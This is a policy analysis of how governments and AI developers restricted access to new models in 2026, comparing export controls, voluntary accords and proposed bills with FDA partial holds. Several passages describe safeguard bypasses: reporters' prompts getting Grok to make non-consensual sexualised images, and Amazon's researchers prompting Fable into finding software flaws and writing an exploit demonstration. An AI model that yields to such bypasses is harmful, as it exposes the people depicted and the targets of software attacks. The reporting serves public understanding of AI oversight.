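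X announced stricter limits on January 14. Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Image creation and editing through that account remained a paid feature. X also said it would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing in countries where such images were illegal.

The measures only partly worked. Reuters reported in February that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain had uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people shown did not consent. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 later that month. These tests covered all the safeguards together, so they do not show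 how well the country block worked.

Payment was a poor criterion for this tier. Paying by card makes a user easier to trace, but it doesn't show that the person in the photograph has agreed. A country block has a similar gap because it depends on the user's location rather than the victim's. If Britain were blocked, someone in a country that wasn't could still make an image of a British woman and send it to Britain. The restriction on all users dealt with the harm more directly, but it had to cover every product with the same function.

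### Are tiers fair, and are they safe?

The main argument for tiers in cybersecurity is that they give defenders a head start. Many defenders also need exemptions to do their ordinary work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that they had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Starting small also gives a developer time to learn. Anthropic went from about 50 hand-picked organisations to open applications in six months, and learned in the process that repair was the bottleneck.

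Critics can fairly object that tiered access favours large, established companies. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell cloud or security services, and got a powerful model months before smaller rivals could apply for it. The justification is that a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software endangers far more people than one in a start-up's, so it should be fixed first. That supports early access for the maintainers of widely used code, but it is a weaker reason to favour one security vendor over another.

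Open applications reduce this problem but don't remove it. Certifications and accreditations cost money, and a town's water company may have nobody to run the model even if it qualifies. In September, OpenAI responded with $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help for water systems, electricity providers, local governments and other essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Partner programmes also help small organisations, but make them depend on the large security firms that have access.

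Foreign researchers have a stronger complaint. Daybreak is not available in every region. Under an October version of its programme rules, Anthropic considers, among other things, a country's legal environment, the risk of diversion and the risk that someone could compel access. It also reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government. Glasswing's foreign members and OpenAI's government partnerships show that these programmes are not closed to other countries. But agencies and infrastructure companies are poor substitutes for independent researchers, who can apply only for the lowest tier. Excluding foreign researchers also puts Americans at risk, because a researcher in Brazil may be the first to notice a flaw in software that American hospitals use.

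Tiers also concentrate risk in trusted accounts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity, but an attacker with the same access could have done so.

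This risk grows with the number of members. If each organisation has an independent 1 percent chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one loses control is 39 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need advanced cyber tools, and at that scale some accounts will almost certainly be compromised. Vetting can make this rarer, but when it happens, the damage would depend mostly on how quickly the developer noticed and closed the account. Being able to close an account is an advantage over stolen weights, which nobody can recall. The need to notice misuse quickly is a reason to be wary of exemptions from logging in the highest tiers.

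## What happened when the US government restricted new AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government limited access to two new Anthropic models, and then to a new series of OpenAI models. Both limits were nominally partial holds on release. The order to Anthropic covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not quickly identify them, so it shut the models off for everyone. OpenAI started with about 20 approved customers and released its models to the public two weeks later.

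| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General public | A small group of Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| June 26 | Nobody | More than 100 US organisations | About 20 approved customers |
| July 1 | General public | Selected US organisations | Approved customers |
| July 9 | General public | Selected US organisations | General public |

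### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards, on June 9. In the weeks before, the company, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that a person close to the company had told Reuters the government approved the release.

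Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. The company now needed a licence from his department before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane put the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

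Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick based his letter on export control law. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain what had changed since the release three days earlier. Anthropic understood from officials that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

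Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, found the bypass. They prompted Fable in a way that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that this convinced officials that users would soon unlock the model's dangerous cyber abilities.

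A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If those requests came before June 12, the government had at least tried something like the discussion FDA must normally attempt before a hold.

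The government had some reason to worry about more than the flaws Amazon reported. Without its safeguards, Fable was far better than Opus 4.8 at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal bypass. A small failure three days after launch could reasonably make officials less confident that the company would find and fix a larger one in time.

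But nationality was a poor basis for the restriction. The bypass worked for anyone who knew it, so an American criminal could have used it, and a foreign intelligence service could have worked through an American's account. Excluding every foreign national and nobody else would therefore have removed only part of the hazard. The government presumably chose nationality because export controls restrict foreigners' access, not because foreigners were the only likely attackers.

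### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It had seen only a narrow bypass, and the government had given it evidence only orally. The company argued that if such a bypass justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release one, since nobody could make safeguards perfectly resistant to bypasses. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

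Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

This comparison works like a control group in a trial. It suggests that Fable added little or no danger on these tasks, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. In the earlier calculation, r (the share of the harm that occurs even under a full hold) would be close to 1 for the flaws Amazon found. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outside experts agreed with it. The comparison does not settle the government's broader worry about what a better bypass might unlock.

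### Could Anthropic have complied more narrowly?

Anthropic probably could not have blocked only foreign nationals from using Fable by that evening. It described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose 100 million people use a model, 60 million of them are foreign nationals, and the developer's nationality check catches 99.9 percent of those. The check would still let through 60,000 people, each of whom could count as a violation. Stopping 99.9 percent of misuse would be excellent for a safeguard, but that rate may not be good enough for a legal duty with criminal penalties and no stated tolerance for error.

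Anthropic also had no direct contact with many of the people using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warned that foreign employees and contractors might reach the model through internal tools, coding software or automated agents. The difficulty varied a good deal from one group to another:

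| Group | What Anthropic needed to know | Prospects for keeping access |
|---|---|---|
| People with their own accounts | Each person's citizenship | Possible after a passport check |
| Businesses using the API | The citizenship of their staff, and sometimes of their customers | Possible if businesses checked this themselves |
| Users of apps with Fable built in | The citizenship of people it had no contact with | Poor |
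| Mythos partners | Which staff at a short list of known organisations were foreign | Fairly good, within days |
| Anthropic's own staff | Citizenship, which an employer can find out | Good, though it would lose the help of foreign engineers |

A narrower service was therefore most realistic for Mythos, and the government allowed one two weeks later. For Fable, Anthropic could perhaps have reopened access to Americans who showed a passport, but it would have needed time to build the citizenship check, and its staff were meeting officials almost every day to get the order lifted. If the check had taken three weeks to build, it would have come too late to be useful.

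A full shutdown also made the order's drawbacks obvious to American customers, which may have helped Anthropic in the talks. There is no sign that the company chose it for this reason, and the short deadline and threatened penalties are enough to explain the decision.

Exemptions for particular countries would have raised the same problem. To use a British exemption, Anthropic would have had to know which of its users were British. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that Britain's government spent the weekend asking for one, and that a source said there was "zero chance" of it. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials thought a global rollback more likely.

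### The security industry's response

On June 14, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who is now chief product officer at the AI security company Corridor, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. More than 100 security experts and executives had signed it by the next day, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026). The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it, and asked for an open and scientific way of assessing AI risks in future.

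In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said the White House was alarmed by the model's ability to write a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on these demonstrations, but security teams use them to understand what to repair. Stamos said only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks, and that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel and ask it to find every security flaw. He also said Chinese open-weight models were not far behind Fable in analysing flaws, so attackers would lose little without it.

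However, if several public models could do what Fable did in Amazon's report, defenders could use those models too, so losing Fable did little to hinder that kind of work. Fable's safeguards already blocked so much security work that people in the field had joked about them on launch day. The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more to defenders, because its vetted users had far fewer restrictions and could not get the same help from Opus 4.8.

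Later in June, after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research, Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). That is strong evidence against the government's reading of this one bypass. But most of the signatories defend networks or sell tools for doing so, and a restriction would harm them more directly than a rare, serious attack on somebody else would.

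### Why the more dangerous model came back first

On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, allowing it to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. He had decided there were adequate safeguards against diversion, which means passing a model to someone who should not have it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the organisations listed in an annex to the letter. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access.

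*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Lutnick did not mention Fable. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was therefore available again, while Fable, which Anthropic had made safer for the public, was not.

This makes more sense as a judgment about users, though it looks backwards if the only question is what each model can do. The government could read a list of 100 organisations, strike out any it distrusted and hold the rest responsible for their accounts, but it could do none of this for the general public. In the terms used earlier, Mythos could do more harm (a larger H) but had a much smaller leaked share, q. Even so, the decision was hard to reconcile with the evidence against Fable, since the bypass gave access only to abilities that other public models already had.

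Lutnick had also changed the restriction to one that Anthropic could enforce. The waiver covered "deemed exports", a legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so a listed organisation apparently did not have to exclude its foreign staff. Anthropic had to check which organisation an account belonged to, which it already knew, rather than each user's nationality.

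Foreign members of Project Glasswing gained nothing from the change, because the annex restored access just to US institutions.

### The new classifier

The controls on both models ended on June 30, after 18 days. Fable returned worldwide on July 1 with a new safeguard classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic said that in the few remaining cases, the model might give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

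The drawback was that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small increase can be noticeable to someone who writes code all day.

Fable sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws, so the classifier probably did little to keep attackers from learning about them. It may have been more useful as proof that Anthropic could close a reported gap within weeks, which matters if the government mainly feared the next bypass.

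Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share information about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass, based on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
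- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can other people find it?

Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first question and apparently low on the second. An agreed scale might therefore have kept the government from acting in June, or at least made it explain why a low score was not reassuring. The FDA sends a sponsor under a hold a letter listing what it has to fix. Officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once the security concerns were resolved, but the standard Anthropic had to meet was never made public.

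After the controls ended, Mythos 5 was still open only to a narrow set of American organisations as of July 9, according to Quartz (2026), while Anthropic worked with the government on wider access. Foreign partners were still restricted, even though the order that had required this was no longer in force.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

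OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Park reported in *The Federal Gate* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff more bluntly that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in practice, OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. About 20 customers had access at first, and OpenAI did not name them.

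This hold was much easier to carry out than the one on Fable, because OpenAI had no existing users to remove and only had to admit the organisations on a list. It was more like opening a trial with one small cohort than stopping treatment for some patients in a large trial.

The hold was still broader than the apparent danger. OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already public, so holding Terra back withheld little new capability. However, all three models did better on a hacking test when they had more time to reason. In OpenAI's tests, even Sol did not produce a complete working attack on Chromium or Firefox, though it found flaws and some of the parts an attack would need. OpenAI did not consider Sol to have reached its "critical" level of cyber risk.

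OpenAI planned to use the preview to check whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Twenty approved customers can test this fairly well, because they will notice when a harmless request fails. OpenAI can learn much less from them about misuse, which it studied with hired testers and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks.

Meanwhile, CAISI evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The public release began 13 days after the preview, on July 9. Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" with the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and Lutnick. But OpenAI had said from the start that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and foreign partners.

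### Officials and the access lists

The government remained involved after that release. CNBC reported on July 17 that officials were now deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources said officials were dictating access. Both accounts could be true in a sense. A developer may be legally free to ignore a request but comply anyway because it has just seen the government take a competitor's models offline.

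President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that let developers volunteer new models for up to 30 days of government testing. The order did not provide for officials to choose customers. The testing framework was complete by August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what officials were supposed to look for.

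Critics with different politics objected to this. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were choosing companies one at a time with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the administration was abandoning its strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, though he had accepted that there was some truth in the fears about Mythos.

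Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called the policy ad hoc and transactional. He pointed out that the agency that stopped Fable was also allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads the agency, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to.

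The complaint about favouritism is the hardest to dismiss, because nobody outside the process knew why some customers got access, and excluded companies had no obvious way to appeal. Altman also confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. There is no evidence that these talks affected the review of GPT-5.6, but a government that owned part of one developer would have a financial interest in how it treated the others.

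### British testers

On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted another reason: "Because they’re American companies".

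The request makes some sense as a way to give American defenders a head start, but it delayed useful safety evidence, and the risk of leakage was low because AISI is a small group of testers in an allied government. AISI's staff had gotten Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, more than Amazon's researchers had reported. If a developer released a model soon after the American review, AISI might have no time to look for similar weaknesses first.

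It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), though it is unclear whether the White House was involved in the earlier case. By October 11 the administration had told developers that they could again give AISI early access, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Going by the dates of the two reports, the request lasted about two and a half weeks, almost exactly as long as the controls on Fable.

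## What law and procedure would a partial hold on AI need?

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict Anthropic's models and restricted OpenAI's by request. Neither method was designed for AI. A law suited to partial holds would let officials stop part of a release and require them to specify which part.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology out of the United States. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also tell a single company by letter that particular exports now need a licence. The rules allow such a letter if, for example, there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military intelligence user in certain countries. Lutnick cited this kind of risk in his order to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls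 on a particular frontier model.

Under the rules on deemed exports, an American company that shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its Texas office needs whatever licence it would need to send the material to India. US permanent residents ordinarily don't count as foreign under these rules. Public accounts of the June order refer only to "foreign nationals", so it is unclear whether a Canadian with a green card could have kept using Fable.

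Export controls can limit a release by model, country, nationality, customer or intended use, and the department can attach conditions to a licence. But they do not cover an American using a model inside the United States, so they cannot directly withhold one capability from everyone. The government can still achieve that by bargaining with the developer. The June order restricted only foreigners, but the classifier that Anthropic added before the controls ended also blocked requests from Americans.

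It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009 the department advised that selling remote computing capacity was a service the export rules did not cover. A model's answers could contain controlled technology, but most do not. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the legal powers behind the order potentially questionable and noted that nobody had designed them with frontier AI in mind. A company would find these points hard to test in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

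### The executive order and the accord

Bullock describes the testing programme under the executive order of June 2, 2026 as voluntary, led by the National Security Agency and focused on offensive cyber capabilities. Its 30-day limit is the same length as FDA's waiting period for a new IND, but a drug sponsor has to wait, and FDA can then stop the trial. An AI developer can decline the government's tests, or take part and release the model whatever the results. The order therefore gives the government no power to stop all or part of a release, although the tests could show which part raises concern.

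The White House accord of September 29 is also voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. They have until December 31 to hire the auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor might find that a company guards one access tier badly, but a voluntary commitment would not let the government close that tier.

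### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under it, the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The word "restrict" leaves room for a partial hold. The Commission could presumably ask a developer to delay publishing a model's weights but keep its chat product open. It could address a single capability by asking for a safeguard such as a stronger classifier. These powers apply only to the EU market, and a recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded. Although Article 93 refers to requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,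 whichever is higher.

Before imposing a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, much as FDA tries to settle a concern before imposing a hold, and may make any resulting promises binding. It must give exact grounds for a measure and, except in urgent cases, allow the provider at least 10 working days to respond. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the Commission to lift a measure after the provider has dealt with the problem.

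The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The bills in Congress

American proposals became stronger during 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have required outside audits of frontier developers. Bullock pointed out that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's findings.

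Their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, added a power to stop a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which would let the Commerce Secretary "suspend or restrict" a model's development, deployment or internal use. Each order would have to state its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for ending it. The summary does not list what a restriction could cover, so an order could presumably apply to a capability, an access tier or a region.

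The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also treats some kinds of access differently. Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it, so outside testers, including British ones, could continue under an order that stopped only deployment. Under the bill, publishing a model's weights or adding a feature can count as a "substantial modification", for which the developer must publish a new report on the model's risks. This requirement is a little like the FDA rule that a sponsor must submit a protocol for each new trial.

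The Secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, this is a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of weapon, unsupervised attacks or crimes by the model, or a loss of control over it. Amazon's bypass of Fable probably would not have qualified on the public evidence, since it exposed only routine security work. But Anthropic could not have relied entirely on its finding that other models did the same work, because the bill excludes publicly accessible information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

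Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. The original bill is still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). The bill would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill's approval requirement as a full licensing system and do not mention approval for part of a release. A regulator that can refuse a licence can often persuade an applicant to ask for less, such as by leaving out a feature. An express power to approve a release with conditions would be better, because the conditions would be on record and the developer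 could challenge them.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, but the power to act against one model might not include the power to restrict only part of it.

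The SAFE AI Act is more explicit about conditions on development. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would resemble a dose cap, but it would apply before a model existed to release.

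A different proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, contains the clearest partial powers. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bipartisan House bill would let regulators throttle a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend its operation or shut it down completely, depending on the severity of the threat.

| Power | Status on December 4, 2026 | What the government could restrict |
|---|---|---|
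| Export controls | In force | Use by particular countries, nationalities or customers, or for particular purposes |
| June executive order | Voluntary | Nothing |
| September accord | Voluntary | Nothing |
| Article 93 | In force in the EU | Availability on the EU market, in whole or part |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | Development, deployment or internal use, in whole or part |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release of a model without approval |
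| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Release of a model, and some aspects of development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Capabilities, access or all operation |

As Bullock describes them, the main state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, cover published safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, but do not cover stopping a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law. Stronger state laws could still pass, because none of the three main federal proposals would currently override them.

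### How the June order compares with an FDA hold

FDA's duties to a sponsor provide a standard for judging the June order and two of the other powers.

| Duty | FDA | June order to Anthropic | FRONTIER Act, July version | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name what is stopped | Yes | Yes, two models for all foreign nationals | Yes | Yes |
| Give written reasons | Within 30 days | A general risk in the letter, evidence only orally | In the order | Yes, exact grounds |
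| Say what would end the hold | In the hold letter | No public standard | In the order | Not expressly |
| Answer by a deadline | 30 days after a complete response | None known | None in the summary, but orders expire | No fixed period |
| Allow reconsideration | Yes, with no deadline | No special procedure known | Administrative hearing and court review | Chance to respond, and court review |

The June order met only the duty to name what it stopped. Export rules provide a general appeal to a senior Commerce official but set no deadline for a decision, and an appeal does not normally suspend the restriction. The government ended the controls quickly, after 18 days, which is less time than FDA may take to answer one complete response. But Anthropic could not have counted on this, and another company with worse access to officials might have waited much longer.

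An FDA hold stays in force until FDA lifts it, but a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Under these limits, FDA's 20-month partial hold on nomlabofusp would have required a provisional order and seven final ones. Automatic expiry would protect developers from a regulator that fails to reply, but it could also let a dangerous capability become available because an agency ran out of staff or missed a deadline.

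The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about what appears to be OpenAI's proposal for federal rules. CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

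But FDA's 30 days may be too slow for AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 five months later, so a 30-day wait would take up about a fifth of that time. OpenAI's limited preview lasted only 13 days. A deadline of a week or two for answering a developer would fit these schedules better, at least when the dispute is about a test the regulator can repeat quickly.

A law on partial AI holds would also need to require the government to give the developer time to apply the restriction, which matters less for drugs. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening, but it could not build a citizenship check that fast. A narrow order with a 90-minute deadline can therefore have the same effect as a full one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too imminent. For urgent cases, a law could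 allow a short full hold and require the government to replace it with a narrower one as soon as the developer had a working check. Officials would also have to ask beforehand whether the developer could tell restricted users or requests from permitted ones.

### Should governments have this power?

Anthropic supports a power to stop releases if Congress defines it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published two days before the June order, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The argument for such a law is that companies can prepare for a published standard and can show a court when officials ignore it.

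But a company that writes its own standard may set it too high. Anthropic later circulated a draft bill whose threshold, much like the FRONTIER Act's, was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

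A high threshold makes more sense for a full hold than for a partial one. A full hold removes all of a model's benefits, so the government should need good evidence of serious harm. Weaker evidence could justify closing one function for two weeks. FDA does not vary its evidence standard this way, but it can impose a hold solely because information is missing. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to this graded approach. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires an imminent catastrophe even for a small restriction.

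OpenAI accepted government approval of customers as a temporary step for GPT-5.6, but not as a default. The best argument for such approval is that a short list is easy to enforce and may be the quickest way to start a release that officials would otherwise delay entirely. OpenAI also limits its own most dangerous cyber tools to approved customers. Unlike the government, it publishes the main conditions for applying, but the government could do the same.

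In June, the Associated Press reported, Trahan objected that appointees were choosing who got access without any legal process. Her bill would send Congress every emergency order and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power. A defender of the administration could answer that export law provided some authority, that OpenAI had agreed to its limits, and that the government could not wait for Congress while a possible danger was growing. Six months later, Congress still had not passed a law. If it passed the SAFE AI Act, the emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the measures would take another 18 months to start.

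The administration has said little in public to justify its speed and secrecy. When the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable and to align the government's agencies, CyberScoop reported. There is a reasonable case for both speed and secrecy, because people can start using a bypass within hours of learning about it, and a detailed public explanation could teach it to them.

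FDA's procedure shows that a process can be fast and confidential and still be fair. FDA can impose a hold by telephone and send its full reasons later. It withholds a good deal from the public, and generally does not reveal that an IND exists unless the sponsor already has, but it tells the sponsor what is wrong. The government could likewise have given Anthropic the technical evidence in confidence and published only the scope of the order and the standard for ending it.

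Some critics worry more about how easily officials could use a partial power. A government will hesitate to shut down a popular model because doing so is disruptive and conspicuous, but it could easily remove one company from a list of approved customers, and few people would notice. Officials could reward friends this way, or ask for one small change after another until they were in effect helping to design the product. Christopher Padilla, the former export control official, also objected to the unpredictability. He considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

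Without a formal partial power, officials could still ban a release outright or make private requests. OpenAI's customer list came from a request, so there was no order for anyone to challenge. Legal limits can make favouritism harder, for example by requiring the government to publish its criteria, explain why it drew the line where it did and set an expiry date for the order. Expiry dates only partly protect against constant interference, because officials can ask for something at each renewal.

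The procedures also protect developers better than customers. FDA must give its written answer to the sponsor, not to a patient who cannot join the trial, and the FRONTIER Act gives the hearing to the developer. A small security firm left off a government list of permitted customers would have no right to a written answer or a hearing, even if its larger competitor was on the list. If a partial hold used such a list, the excluded firms would be most likely to suffer from favouritism, so they would need their own way to apply and appeal.
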